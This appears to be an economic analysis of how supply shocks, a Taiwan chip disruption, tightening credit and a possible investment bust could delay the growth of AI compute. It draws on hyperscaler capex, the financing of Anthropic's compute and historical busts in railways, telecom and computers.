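Prices can rise because supply has fallen or because demand has grown. An outside shock, such as a tariff or a factory closure, makes compute more expensive and leaves buyers with less of it. When AI companies bid up the price of a scarce part, they usually still get more of it, and the growth trend already reflects some of the price increase. Treating the whole increase as a separate drag on growth would count that part twice. Demand-driven shortages tend to ease when AI spending falls, but until then they can still slow growth because some of the money goes to higher prices instead of more compute.

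Memory is the clearest case of a shortage caused by AI demand. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in December 2026 in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. IDC expects phone and PC shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026. Much of the lost supply has been memory for phones and PCs, because AI companies are outbidding consumer electronics makers.

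AI developers still pay more for memory. By CSIS's figures, the chips in storage equipment make up roughly 9.6% of a data centre's cost, so doubling their price would delay compute by about three weeks if compute is growing 5× a year. Servers also contain memory, and if all memory made up a fifth of the total cost, doubling its price would delay compute by 1.4 months.

Electricity prices have a fairly small effect on the cost of compute. CSIS cites an estimate of $10 million per megawatt for the building, power and cooling, which implies about $29 million per megawatt for the whole facility. Running one megawatt of equipment around the clock for five years costs $3.5 million at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the price of electricity doubled, the five-year cost of construction and power would rise by about 11%, causing a delay of about three weeks at 5× growth.

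A jump in the price of gas would be an outside shock, unlike data centres' own demand for power. The International Energy Agency expects that demand to more than double worldwide over five years, according to The National. Delays in getting power are a bigger problem for developers than high power prices.

CFR reports that orders for transformers, circuit breakers and switchgear, some of them for data centres, already exceeded factory production before the 2025 tariffs raised import prices. CFR also argues that tighter immigration policy has worsened a shortage of construction workers that is now the leading cause of project delays. Immigrants make up a quarter of the building trades. Declines in housing and commercial construction should free some workers for data centres, but CFR finds that contractors are still struggling to fill jobs.

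These price rises are manageable even when combined. If metal tariffs add 2.9% to construction costs, and the prices of electricity and the chips in storage equipment both double, the five-year cost of a data centre rises by about 22%. That would delay compute growth by 1.5 months if compute would otherwise grow 5× a year, or 2.6 months if it would grow 2.5×.

### If Taiwan stopped supplying chips

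A war, blockade or major earthquake could interrupt the supply of chips from Taiwan, home of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. Buyers could spend more to outbid each other for the remaining chips, but this could not replace the missing ones.

CSIS estimates that Taiwan supplies 44.2% of US logic chips, the kind that carry out calculations, counting both imported and domestic chips. It warns that Taiwan's share of the chips in data centres could well be higher. Taiwan also shipped $86 billion of assembled servers to the United States in 2025, more than Mexico did.

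The next table shows how losing part of the supply of new chips for one or three years would affect a compute stock that normally grows 2.5× a year. It assumes that other suppliers keep growing at the normal rate and that installed chips keep working. The 44% row uses CSIS's estimate, and the rows with higher shares show the effect of greater dependence.

| Share of new chips lost | Delay after one year | Delay after three years |
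|---|---|---|
| 44% | 4 months | 7 months |
| 75% | 8 months | 16 months |
| 90% | 10 months | 24 months |

Three years is a realistic time to consider because new chip factories in the United States take more than three years on average to go from permit application to first production, about a year and a half longer than in Taiwan. CSIS's figure excludes the time needed to reach full output. Factories already under construction would help sooner. But other suppliers would probably struggle to keep growing at 2.5× a year during such a crisis, and a severe global recession could follow, so the delays could be longer than the table shows. AI companies could shorten the delays by outbidding phone makers for the remaining advanced chips, as they have done with memory.

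The higher cost of making chips outside Taiwan would be a minor problem by comparison. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has said that production costs at its Arizona plant are 50% higher than in Taiwan. If the price of every chip rose by that much, a data centre would cost 27% more. That would delay compute by 1.8 months if it were growing 5× a year, or about three months at 2.5× a year.

Dependence on Taiwan should fall as new factories open. *Short-Circuited* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, projects that the United States will make nearly 30% of the world's leading-edge chips by the end of the decade, up from almost none in 2022. CSIS gives a similar share for 2032 and says reaching it will depend on continued government incentives. An interruption to Taiwan's supply in the early 2030s would therefore probably do less damage than one in 2027, but most leading-edge chips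 would still be made outside the United States.

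## Who pays for AI compute, and how would a downturn reach them?

The money for AI compute comes from the hyperscalers' existing businesses, lenders, investors who buy shares in AI companies, and AI customers. Early in the boom, the hyperscalers mostly built with their own cash. In the third quarter of 2026, three of the four largest spent more than their businesses brought in, so further growth depends partly on outside money. A credit squeeze alone would probably trim their spending, but a recession that also cut their income could stop it from growing.

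### Capital expenditure from 2025 to 2027

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025 and will spend $720 billion to $760 billion in 2026, according to NDTV (2026). NDTV Profit reports that analysts expect about $1.04 trillion in 2027. If 2026 spending reaches the top of its range, growth would slow from 85% in 2026 to 37% in 2027, with no recession assumed.

| Year | Capex of the four companies | Growth in spending | Approximate growth in computing power bought |
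|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $410 billion | | |
| 2026 | $760 billion | 85% | 2.8× |
| 2027 (forecast) | $1.04 trillion | 37% | 2.0× |

The last column multiplies the growth in spending by the 1.49× yearly improvement in price-performance. On these figures, purchases of new computing power would end 2027 about three and a half months behind where 2026's growth rate would have put them. This is only a rough guide, because capex also pays for other things, such as Amazon's robots and satellites.

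The 2026 figure may be slightly high. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*) and Microsoft $175 billion (CNA, *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*). Adding the midpoints of Alphabet's and Meta's forecasts, $200 billion and $140 billion, brings the total to about $735 billion. On that total, growth would slow from 79% to 41%.

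The 2027 forecast may well be too low. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) describes a Barron's analysis of forecasts for the four companies and Oracle. Analysts had raised their 2027 estimates by an average of 183% since first making them, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. But to match 2026's growth, spending in 2027 would have to reach about $1.4 trillion, far above the current forecast.

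### How a downturn reaches each source of money

A recession, a rise in interest rates and a fall in share prices often happen together, but they affect funding in different ways. The timings in this table are rough estimates.

| Source | Recession | Higher interest rates | Lower share prices | Time before spending falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' operating cash | Advertising and retail income weakens | Little direct effect | Shareholders press for restraint | Two to four quarters |
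| Debt and leases | Lenders demand more protection or withdraw | New borrowing costs more | Lenders become more cautious | Weeks for new deals, years for signed ones |
| Share sales by AI companies | Investors hold on to their cash | Bonds become more attractive than shares | Owners must give up a larger stake | Until existing cash runs low |
| Customers' payments | Households and firms cut their use | Indebted customers have less to spend | Start-up customers run short of money | Weeks for pay-as-you-go use, years for long contracts |

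### Cash from existing businesses

Operating cash flow is the cash that a company's business brings in after running costs. Free cash flow is what remains after capex, so a company with negative free cash flow has to use savings, borrow or sell shares. These are the figures for July to September 2026:

| Company | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $77.3 billion | −$35 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
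| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Total | $208.8 billion | −$27.6 billion |

Amazon's capex figure is from *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an analysis on the German site aktiencheck.de, and its free cash flow is from Jefferies, an investment bank, as reported in NDTV Profit. The other rows use company results reported by CNA and in *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (IBTimes UK, 2026) and *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (TradingCenter.it, 2026).

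The deficits come from faster building, since the underlying businesses are still growing. Amazon (2026) reported that its operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion in the year to September, but its free cash flow went from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion. Alphabet had its first quarter of negative free cash flow in 22 years as a public company in the spring of 2026, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*.

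A recession would reduce this cash by cutting spending on advertising and shopping. Advertisers can cut their budgets within weeks, and advertising brought in $82 billion of Alphabet's $127.6 billion revenue in the third quarter. Alphabet's search revenue growth had already slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third. Sales at Amazon's online stores grew only 2%.

Companies' savings would delay a downturn's effect on construction. Alphabet must spend $63 billion to $73 billion on capex in the last quarter of 2026 to meet its plan for the year, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). If it kept spending the midpoint, $68 billion a quarter, while a recession cut its quarterly operating cash flow by a fifth, from $42.3 billion to $33.8 billion, it would fall short by about $34 billion a quarter. Its $265.1 billion of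 cash and securities would cover that shortfall for almost two years without new borrowing. Amazon has a larger deficit and would need outside money sooner, while Microsoft still has cash to spare.

Alphabet's management might not want to use up its savings. Its shares fell 12.3% the day after it published these results, cutting its market value by about $500 billion. Even so, Alphabet and Amazon told investors in October that they would spend significantly more in 2027. Falling share prices had not yet changed their plans, although data-centre companies had indicated in July that they might slow spending if necessary, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*.

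Rising share prices have also inflated some hyperscalers' reported profits. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, helped by a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion that came mainly from its stake in Anthropic. Such gains bring in no cash until Amazon sells shares, so a fall in Anthropic's value would make Amazon's reported profits much lower without changing the cash available for data centres.

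### Bonds and leases

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Goldman Sachs expects them to add $400 billion of debt in 2027.

Leases are an even larger commitment. At the end of 2025, the five largest hyperscalers had committed to $969 billion in future data-centre rent, according to NDTV. Of this, $662 billion was not on their balance sheets, usually because the leases had not yet begun. That $662 billion was more than all the debt on their balance sheets. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments of various kinds, some running past 2031.

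Long commitments make compute growth more stable at first. A company that has signed a 15-year lease still owes rent in a recession, so the developer has good reason to finish the building. But the rent also uses money that the company might have spent on chips. If the company's income falls, it can't cut the rent, so it has to make all its cuts in the flexible part of its budget.

Higher interest rates affect new borrowing straight away, but companies keep paying the old rate on existing fixed-rate bonds until they have to replace them. The increase affects AI companies sooner than most because they need to borrow so much each year.

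### How lenders financed Anthropic's computers

A young AI company can borrow far more than its own income would normally support if a stronger company shares the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces almost $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's computing. Anthropic announced the plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue (recent sales converted into a yearly rate) was less than $9 billion.

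The larger part of the debt, $34.5 billion, pays for more than one gigawatt of computing systems based on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The arrangement works as follows:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the systems for five years.
2. A company created for this deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money. The lenders include global banks and funds run by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone.
3. AI XPV Platform buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic. It receives the loan in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with about $24 billion due by summer 2027.
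4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the lenders.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom, which benefits from TPU sales, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. It then covers any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

Broadcom's promise in the last step is a backstop, a commitment by a stronger company to cover part of lenders' losses. Lenders could choose between three classes of debt, known as tranches:

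| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaulted while it still owed the full $34.5 billion, and the equipment sold for half that amount, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive all $17.25 billion from the sale. Broadcom would pay them the remaining $12.75 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would get nothing. This risk explains why B lenders receive 2.75 percentage points more interest than A2 lenders. Epoch AI treats that difference as the most that Broadcom's backstop could be worth, because A2 lenders are also repaid first.

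Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. At each site, a project company borrows to build the data centre, then rents it to Fluidstack, a data-centre operator that supplies Anthropic. Google covers some of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At Lake Mariner, a site owned by the developer TeraWulf, the project company borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. Google's support there begins only when each lease does, so lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction. In return for its support, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

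Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. It stresses that investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection and arranged much of the debt before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend to use the same financing structure for more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by 2028.

The deal also shows roughly how much higher interest rates matter. Raising the rate from 5.75% to 8.5% on a five-year loan for computers, repaid in equal yearly instalments, increases each payment by 7.6%. That would delay compute by about two and a half weeks if compute is growing 5× a year, or a month if it is growing 2.5×. Payments for buildings would rise more because companies spread them over longer periods. On a 20-year loan, the same rate change would increase payments by 24%. Even so, expensive credit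 would slow compute growth far less than lenders refusing to lend.

### Would lenders do the same in a downturn?

Anthropic's backers made these deals during a boom. The deals show that investors will lend large sums based on an AI company's future revenue when revenue is rising quickly, but they are much weaker evidence of what investors would do when it is falling.

The backstops would also be weaker in a slump, when lenders would need them most. Broadcom earns money when AI companies buy more TPU systems, and Google both sells those systems and spends heavily on its own data centres. If AI demand collapsed, both would lose income just as borrowers began to default. The equipment would lose value too, because other failed companies would be selling theirs. Lenders' three protections against default (the lease, the equipment and the backstop) therefore all depend on the health of the AI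 industry.

Google could probably still honour its existing promises, because its parent, Alphabet, holds cash and securities worth more than 17 times the debt on all five data centres. Extending the system is harder. If each of the planned 20 gigawatts needed $29 billion of protection, Broadcom or another company would have to promise about $580 billion. The exposure at any one time would be lower, since it shrinks as AI companies make their payments, but still very large for one supplier. Lenders may need less protection if AI companies build up a record of steady payments.

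Autumn 2026 was a mild test of higher borrowing costs. The yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds, which influences the cost of most long-term borrowing, passed 5% in mid-September for the first time since 2023. It stood at 5.12% on 24 September, near its highest since 2007. From October, lenders also demanded more interest above Treasury yields (a wider spread) on bonds from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Christopher Wood of Jefferies warned that AI investment might peak much earlier than expected, which would put the $1.04 trillion forecast at risk.

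Oracle has been under the most strain of the large builders. In the year to May 2026 it spent $55.7 billion on capex but had only $32.0 billion of operating cash, according to IBTimes UK's *Oracle Stock Under Pressure From Existing $125B Debt*. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, one step above junk, the grade for riskier borrowers. Moody's and Fitch rate it one step higher.

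Protos' *Nvidia's bad news is even worse for Oracle* reports that Oracle paid 4.6% in February on bonds due in 2029, but 7% in November on bonds due the same year. Its spread over Treasuries widened from 0.95 to 2.40 percentage points, so about three-fifths of the increase came from lenders' worries about Oracle and the rest from higher interest rates generally.

Lenders were still willing to lend. Orders for Oracle's $10 billion November bond sale reached $38 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, also went ahead with a $3.1 billion financing, although the yield rose from 7.62% to 8.36%. So far the squeeze has mostly raised borrowing costs, which supports Epoch AI's conclusion for the near term.

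Investor pressure can slow construction even when loans are available, as Oracle's plans show. On 28 October, Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new money through fiscal 2030, and it raised the full amount within a week. It expects capex to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and to fall in 2029. Oracle plans to spend about $92.5 billion this fiscal year, an eighth as much as the four largest hyperscalers combined, so a slowdown in its spending would have a limited effect on the total, much smaller than the effect of a similar promise by Amazon.

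### Selling shares

AI companies can also sell shares to raise money they never have to repay. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock-market listing, the largest ever, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The shares briefly fell below their listing price but by early December stood 45% above it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Without revenue, the $81 billion would cover about two years of spending at that rate, or about nine months if the spending kept growing fourfold a year.

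OpenAI has had a harder time raising money. It wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. At the new valuation, it would have to sell about 1.6% of the company. If its valuation halved, raising the same $20 billion would mean selling 3.2%, which its owners could still accept. The greater danger is that investors stop buying shares because they doubt OpenAI can ever pay its bills.

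OpenAI has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that would be almost $190 billion a year, compared with annualised revenue of $50 billion. The company had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it could get through a few bad quarters without new investors. The payments probably start lower and rise later, which would give it more time. In a longer slump, it would have to renegotiate its contracts or cut its purchases.

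Higher interest rates make shares harder to sell because investors can earn more without taking risks. A share that costs 30 times the company's expected yearly profit has an earnings yield of about 3.3%, well below the 5% on a ten-year Treasury bond. Buyers accept the lower figure only if they expect profits to grow quickly. Unprofitable AI companies depend even more on such expectations, so bad news about revenue can affect their funding within days.

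### Payments from customers

Revenue growth is the strongest argument that AI investment can continue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's passed $25 billion in February and reached about $50 billion by the end of September. Anthropic now earns more than OpenAI, so their combined annualised revenue is probably more than $100 billion.

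The cloud businesses are growing quickly too. In the third quarter, revenue rose 39% from a year earlier to $46.0 billion at Amazon Web Services, 48% to $33.2 billion at Microsoft's Azure and 103% to $30.7 billion at Google Cloud, or about 56% for the three combined. Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft's capex for the quarter was $4.8 billion below its forecast because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, which suggests that the company was short of finished data centres rather than money.

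But OpenAI's growth stopped in the autumn. Its annualised revenue at the end of November was still about $50 billion, almost 20% below its internal target for the quarter. People familiar with the matter blamed the weak reception of its GPT-6.2 model, so the stall may reflect competition more than falling demand for AI. Two months is also too short a period to establish a trend. Even so, shares in SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, fell by as much as 10% on the news.

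In a recession, customers who pay for what they use could cut back within weeks, and monthly subscribers could cancel almost as quickly. Long contracts give cloud companies more protection. Amazon has $578 billion of unfulfilled orders, Google Cloud $561 billion and Oracle $664 billion. This protection lasts only as long as the customers can pay, and some of the largest are AI companies that rely on investors.

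Revenue figures can therefore make the industry look less dependent on investors than it is. When OpenAI uses investors' money to rent computers from Oracle, the payment appears as Oracle's revenue, which Oracle can use to reassure its own lenders. S&P estimates that OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's unfilled orders, according to *Oracle Aktie* (2026), another aktiencheck.de analysis. Oracle has promised $288 billion in rent under leases that last 15 to 19 years, while its contract with OpenAI reportedly lasts about five years. If OpenAI left at the end of its contract, Oracle would owe at least another decade of rent on many of those buildings.

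### If outside money dried up in 2027

Bank of America expects hyperscalers to have capex of $1.163 trillion and free cash flow of −$163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24. These figures imply operating cash flow of $1 trillion. If a credit squeeze cut off all outside funding and the companies used none of their savings, they could still spend that $1 trillion on capex, provided they paid no dividends and bought back no shares. Capex would be 14% below the forecast, delaying compute by about one month if it were growing 5× a year, or two months at 2.5×.

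If a recession also left operating cash a fifth below the forecast, the companies could spend $800 billion. According to Mint, the five largest hyperscalers are on course to spend almost exactly that much in 2026. Their spending would therefore stop growing for a year, which would delay training compute by seven to ten months at 5× annual growth.

The calculation assumes that both totals include the same five companies and that one company's spare cash can fund another's shortfall. But Microsoft would have money left over while Amazon and Oracle ran short, and Microsoft might not spend its surplus on AI. Savings, however, would help close the gap, since Alphabet alone has enough to cover all $163 billion.

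The effect on training would also depend on which companies lost their funding. Google and Meta can pay for large training runs from their advertising income. OpenAI and Anthropic need investors, lenders or financially stronger partners to keep expanding, so a slump could slow their model development even while the world's total AI compute kept growing.

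## What did past downturns do to technology investment?

Past downturns have affected technology investment unevenly. American spending on telecom networks halved in the three years after 2000 and was still below its peak in 2024. Google cut its capital spending by two-thirds in 2009, then spent far more in 2010 than it had before the crisis. Overbuilding did more lasting damage than recession. If AI capital spending fell as telecom spending did after 2000, the world's compute stock would be about 19 months behind after three years, and training compute could be almost three years behind.

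### The episodes side by side

Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) gives yearly figures for British railway investment, and USTelecom's *2021 Broadband Capex Report* (2022) gives them for investment in American telecom networks. Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* covers American business spending on computers. In the table, recovery time runs from the peak until spending returned to that level.

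| Episode | Fall in yearly spending | Time to fall | Peak to recovery | Main source of money | What stayed useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, from 1847 | 77% | 4 years | Nearly 20 years | Individual shareholders | Almost all the lines |
| US telecom networks, from 2000 | 52% | 3 years | Not recovered by 2024 | Operating cash, shares and debt | Ducts and much of the cable |
| US business computers, from 2000 | 23% | 1 year | 3 years | Company budgets, some venture capital | Machines, for a few years |
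| Google, from 2008 | 66% | 1 year | 2 years | Operating cash | Its existing data centres |
| Hyperscalers, 2020 | None | | | Operating cash | Everything |
| Hyperscalers, 2022 | Roughly flat for a year | | | Operating cash | Everything |

### Railways kept growing after the crash

British railway investment rose from £5.0 million (1% of GDP) in 1844 to £43.9 million (7.3%) in 1847. It fell to £9.9 million by 1851 and stayed between £9 million and £13 million for the rest of the decade. According to Odlyzko, only the railway boom of the 1860s matched the 1840s boom in money invested, and it was considerably smaller relative to the economy.

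Railway shares peaked in mid-1845, two years before railway investment did. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, explains that investors put down a small deposit, perhaps £1 on a £20 share, and the company called for the rest as work went on. By 1850 most shareholders regretted investing, but the companies still spent as much that year as in 1845, because a finished line would earn a little while an abandoned one would earn nothing. They had built only about half of the 8,000 miles that Parliament approved during the boom.

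Britain had 75% more miles of railway in service in 1851 than in 1847, even though yearly investment had fallen by 77%. A stock of AI chips would also keep growing after a similar fall in investment.

In an earlier railway boom, investment rose from £6.0 million in 1837, the year of a financial panic, to £11.0 million in 1839, and the shareholders eventually did well. A crash in AI shares would therefore not prove that AI investment was about to collapse, and any collapse might come a year or two after the crash.

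### Telecom and computers after 2000

The telecom boom followed changes in technology and regulation, including a 1996 law that opened the American market to more competition. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, find that forecasts for the industry became highly uncertain and turned out to be very wrong. Odlyzko told Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* that carriers were building for internet traffic that grew tenfold a year, when it was only doubling. After two years, a network built for tenfold growth would have 25 times the capacity it needed.

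American telecom capex fell from $118.1 billion in 2000 to $57.0 billion in 2003. According to USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report*, it was $89.6 billion in 2024, 24% below the 2000 peak before adjusting for inflation. Doms finds an even steeper fall among publicly traded carriers, from $121 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002.

Some of the young carriers depended heavily on investors. Level 3 Communications, for example, raised nearly $2.2 billion in a single offering in February 2000 (Los Angeles Times, 2002). Carriers were also slow to stop building. Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures* reports that their revenue peaked in 1998 but their capital spending didn't peak until 2000, partly because they were bound by two- to three-year construction contracts.

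Investment in computers recovered much faster. American businesses spent 23.4% less on computers in 2001, but prices fell by about a fifth that year, so the amount of computing equipment they bought fell by only 3.5%. By the end of 2003, they were spending slightly more than at the end of 2000 and buying 66% more equipment.

The dot-com bust is probably the closest historical parallel to a delay in compute. Between 1995 and 2000, the quantity of computers that businesses bought, adjusted for quality, grew 35.6% a year. It grew 66% in total over the next three years, but would have grown 149% at the earlier rate, so the bust delayed purchases by about 16 months. The actual delay may have been shorter, since the boom had inflated the earlier growth rate.

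Doms estimates that telecom companies accounted for more than two-thirds of the fall in IT spending in 2001, and nearly all of the further fall in 2002. Most other businesses had not overbuilt. In AI, the companies that might be overbuilding also make up most of the market. Analysts expect five hyperscalers (the usual four plus Oracle) to account for 52% of capex by S&P 500 companies in 2028, up from 13% in 2020 and 30% in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). If they cut back together, the chips would have few other buyers.

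### Google and Microsoft in the financial crisis

Google's *Form 10-K* (2011) shows capex of $2.36 billion in 2008, $0.81 billion in 2009 and $4.02 billion in 2010. Capex fell in 2009 even though revenue grew 9% that year and operating cash flow rose from $7.9 billion to $9.3 billion.

Google's capital spending fell to $139 million in the second quarter of 2009, from $698 million a year earlier (Miller, 2009, *Google Slashes CapEx Even Further*). *Google CapEx Edges Higher in Q4* (Miller, 2010) attributes this "breather" to the company's building boom of 2007 and 2008, which had left it with enough data centres to wait before building more.

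Microsoft kept its capex nearly flat at $3.1 billion in the year to June 2009, then cut it by 37% the following year. That same year, its operating cash flow rose to $24.1 billion and it spent $11.3 billion buying back shares. Amazon's *Form 10-K* for 2009 shows capex rising from $333 million to $373 million, though much of this spending had little to do with computing.

A company with plenty of cash may still stop building if it has spare capacity and the outlook is poor. Alphabet has the savings to keep building through a recession, but Google also had the money in 2009 and chose not to spend it. Today, though, cloud companies are short of capacity.

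The 2008 financial crisis doesn't show how AI training would respond to a downturn, because researchers in 2009 trained their models on small numbers of ordinary processors, and hyperscaler budgets had almost no effect on their work.

### Why 2020 and 2022 are weak evidence

Training compute kept growing through the pandemic recession and the interest-rate rises that began in 2022. It grew about 4.5× a year between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023.

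Hyperscaler capex grew much more slowly. It was 0.3% of American GDP in 2019, or roughly $65 billion, and Wachter and Wachter (2026) put it at $155 billion for five companies in 2022. Then it seems to have stalled. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* finds growth of 70% a year from early 2023, on course for $770 billion in 2026. Working back along that trend gives about $157 billion for 2023, almost the same as in 2022. (The two sources may define capex slightly differently.)

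Training could grow in a year of flat capex because it was a tiny part of the total. GPT-4's final training run probably cost about $50 million, a figure scaled down from Grok 4's estimated $490 million and adjusted for the higher price of computing when GPT-4 was trained. The run's cost was 0.03% of the five companies' capex in 2022. Even if buying the machines cost ten times as much as the run, a hyperscaler could have multiplied its training budget several times by trimming other spending.

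That is no longer possible on the same scale. AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that a further acceleration in building would require "dramatic economic changes". The companies also have less spare cash. In 2021, S&P 500 companies held cash worth 3.3 times their annual capex, three times the ratio at the dot-com peak, but S&P Global says they have been running down those reserves since. Epoch AI finds that hyperscalers' operating cash flow has grown about 23% a year since early 2023, a third as fast as their capex. The pandemic recession was also unusual because it pushed work and shopping online, which raised demand for data centres.

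The rate rises are slightly better evidence. Apollo's *AI Boom* points out that higher rates reduced office construction but not data-centre construction, and argues that the rising share prices of the largest technology companies ultimately financed the data centres. S&P Global finds that investment booms have usually continued despite tighter monetary policy, and end when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. If Apollo is right, a fall in share prices threatens AI investment more than a rise in interest rates does. Technology shares fell sharply in 2022 and capex stalled the next year, which is consistent with this view, but that is only one episode.

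### How fast could the AI boom unwind?

Torsten Slok is Apollo's chief economist. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*, compares three American investment booms by their share of GDP:

| Boom | Peak share of GDP | Total rise, percentage points | Fastest rise, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 1.2% (2000) | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Housing | 6.6% (2005) | 2.2 | 0.5 |
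| Data centres | 3.1% (2027, forecast) | 2.5 | 0.85 |

Slok warns that an investment boom that grows by 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year can shrink at a similar pace. If investment started at 3.1% of GDP, that pace would cut it by 27% after one year and 55% after two, slightly more than telecom investment fell in three years.

Investment could fall even faster than it rose. By Slok's figures, housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008, which is more than a point a year and about twice as fast as it had risen. British railway investment rose faster than 0.85 points a year, gaining about 2.1 points of GDP a year between 1844 and 1847, then lost about 1.6 points a year over the next three years.

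The 0.85 figure has two weaknesses. It runs from 2025 to 2027, so it depends on analysts' forecasts for next year. It also compares the companies' worldwide spending with American GDP, although they build in many countries and import most of their servers. A collapse in this spending would therefore reduce American GDP by less than an equal fall in house-building would, but that would not lessen the harm to compute.

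### The telecom bust applied to AI

The next table shows what would happen if AI capex peaked in 2026 at $760 billion, the top of the range for the four largest hyperscalers, and then followed the path of American telecom spending after 2000. It assumes that price-performance keeps improving 1.49× a year, that companies retire no chips, and that without the downturn the compute stock would have grown 2.5× a year and training compute 5×. The last column also assumes that training budgets rise and fall with capex.

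| Year | Spending compared with peak | Capex | Computing power bought (2026 = 1) | Delay to compute stock | Delay to training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 94% | $718 billion | 1.4 | 0.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 2028 | 61% | $463 billion | 1.4 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 2029 | 48% | $367 billion | 1.6 | 1.6 years | 2.7 years |
| 2032 | 59% | $451 billion | 6.5 | 3.4 years | 4.8 years |

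In 2029, at the bottom of the slump, companies would still buy 60% more computing power than in 2026, because each dollar would buy more than three times as much. But they would be far behind the old trend. If growth then returned to its old rate, the delay would stay at 1.6 years for the compute stock and 2.7 years for training. But six years after the telecom peak, carriers were still spending only 59% as much as they had at the peak. If AI spending followed that path, the delays would keep growing.

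The delays depend only on the percentage changes, not on the dollar figure at the peak, so a bust that began in 2028 from a much higher level would cause the same delays.

Milder precedents give shorter delays, but the difference is smaller than one might expect. If AI capex followed the path of business spending on computers after 2000, it would be back above its peak in three years. The compute stock would still be 1.3 years late and training compute 2.2 years late, because spending would have barely grown over three years when it would otherwise have grown fast. If AI capex instead followed Google's after 2008, which fell sharply for a year and then recovered strongly, the delays after two years would be about 7 months for the stock and 14 months for training compute.

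### Chips that last three to six years

Railway routes have stayed useful for more than a century. Fibre cable wears out sooner, but much of its cost comes from burying ducts that last for decades and can take new cable. AI chips last perhaps three to six years before they fail or become too inefficient to be worth running.

After an AI bust, AI developers could keep using existing data centres for their original purpose. Many commentators nevertheless conclude that a bust would leave little behind. Carlotta Perez of University College London told Transformer that AI data centres resemble expensive steel plants more than railways, because they add production capacity without opening up new markets. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School added that they are hard to convert to other work, since GPUs are poor at general computing and many sites are far from users. These are good reasons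 to doubt that the wider economy would gain something as valuable as a railway network, but they matter less for AI compute because developers would not need to convert the data centres.

If every chip in the telecom example stopped working after three years, the compute stock would fall only three or four months further behind, because old chips make up a small share of such a fast-growing stock.

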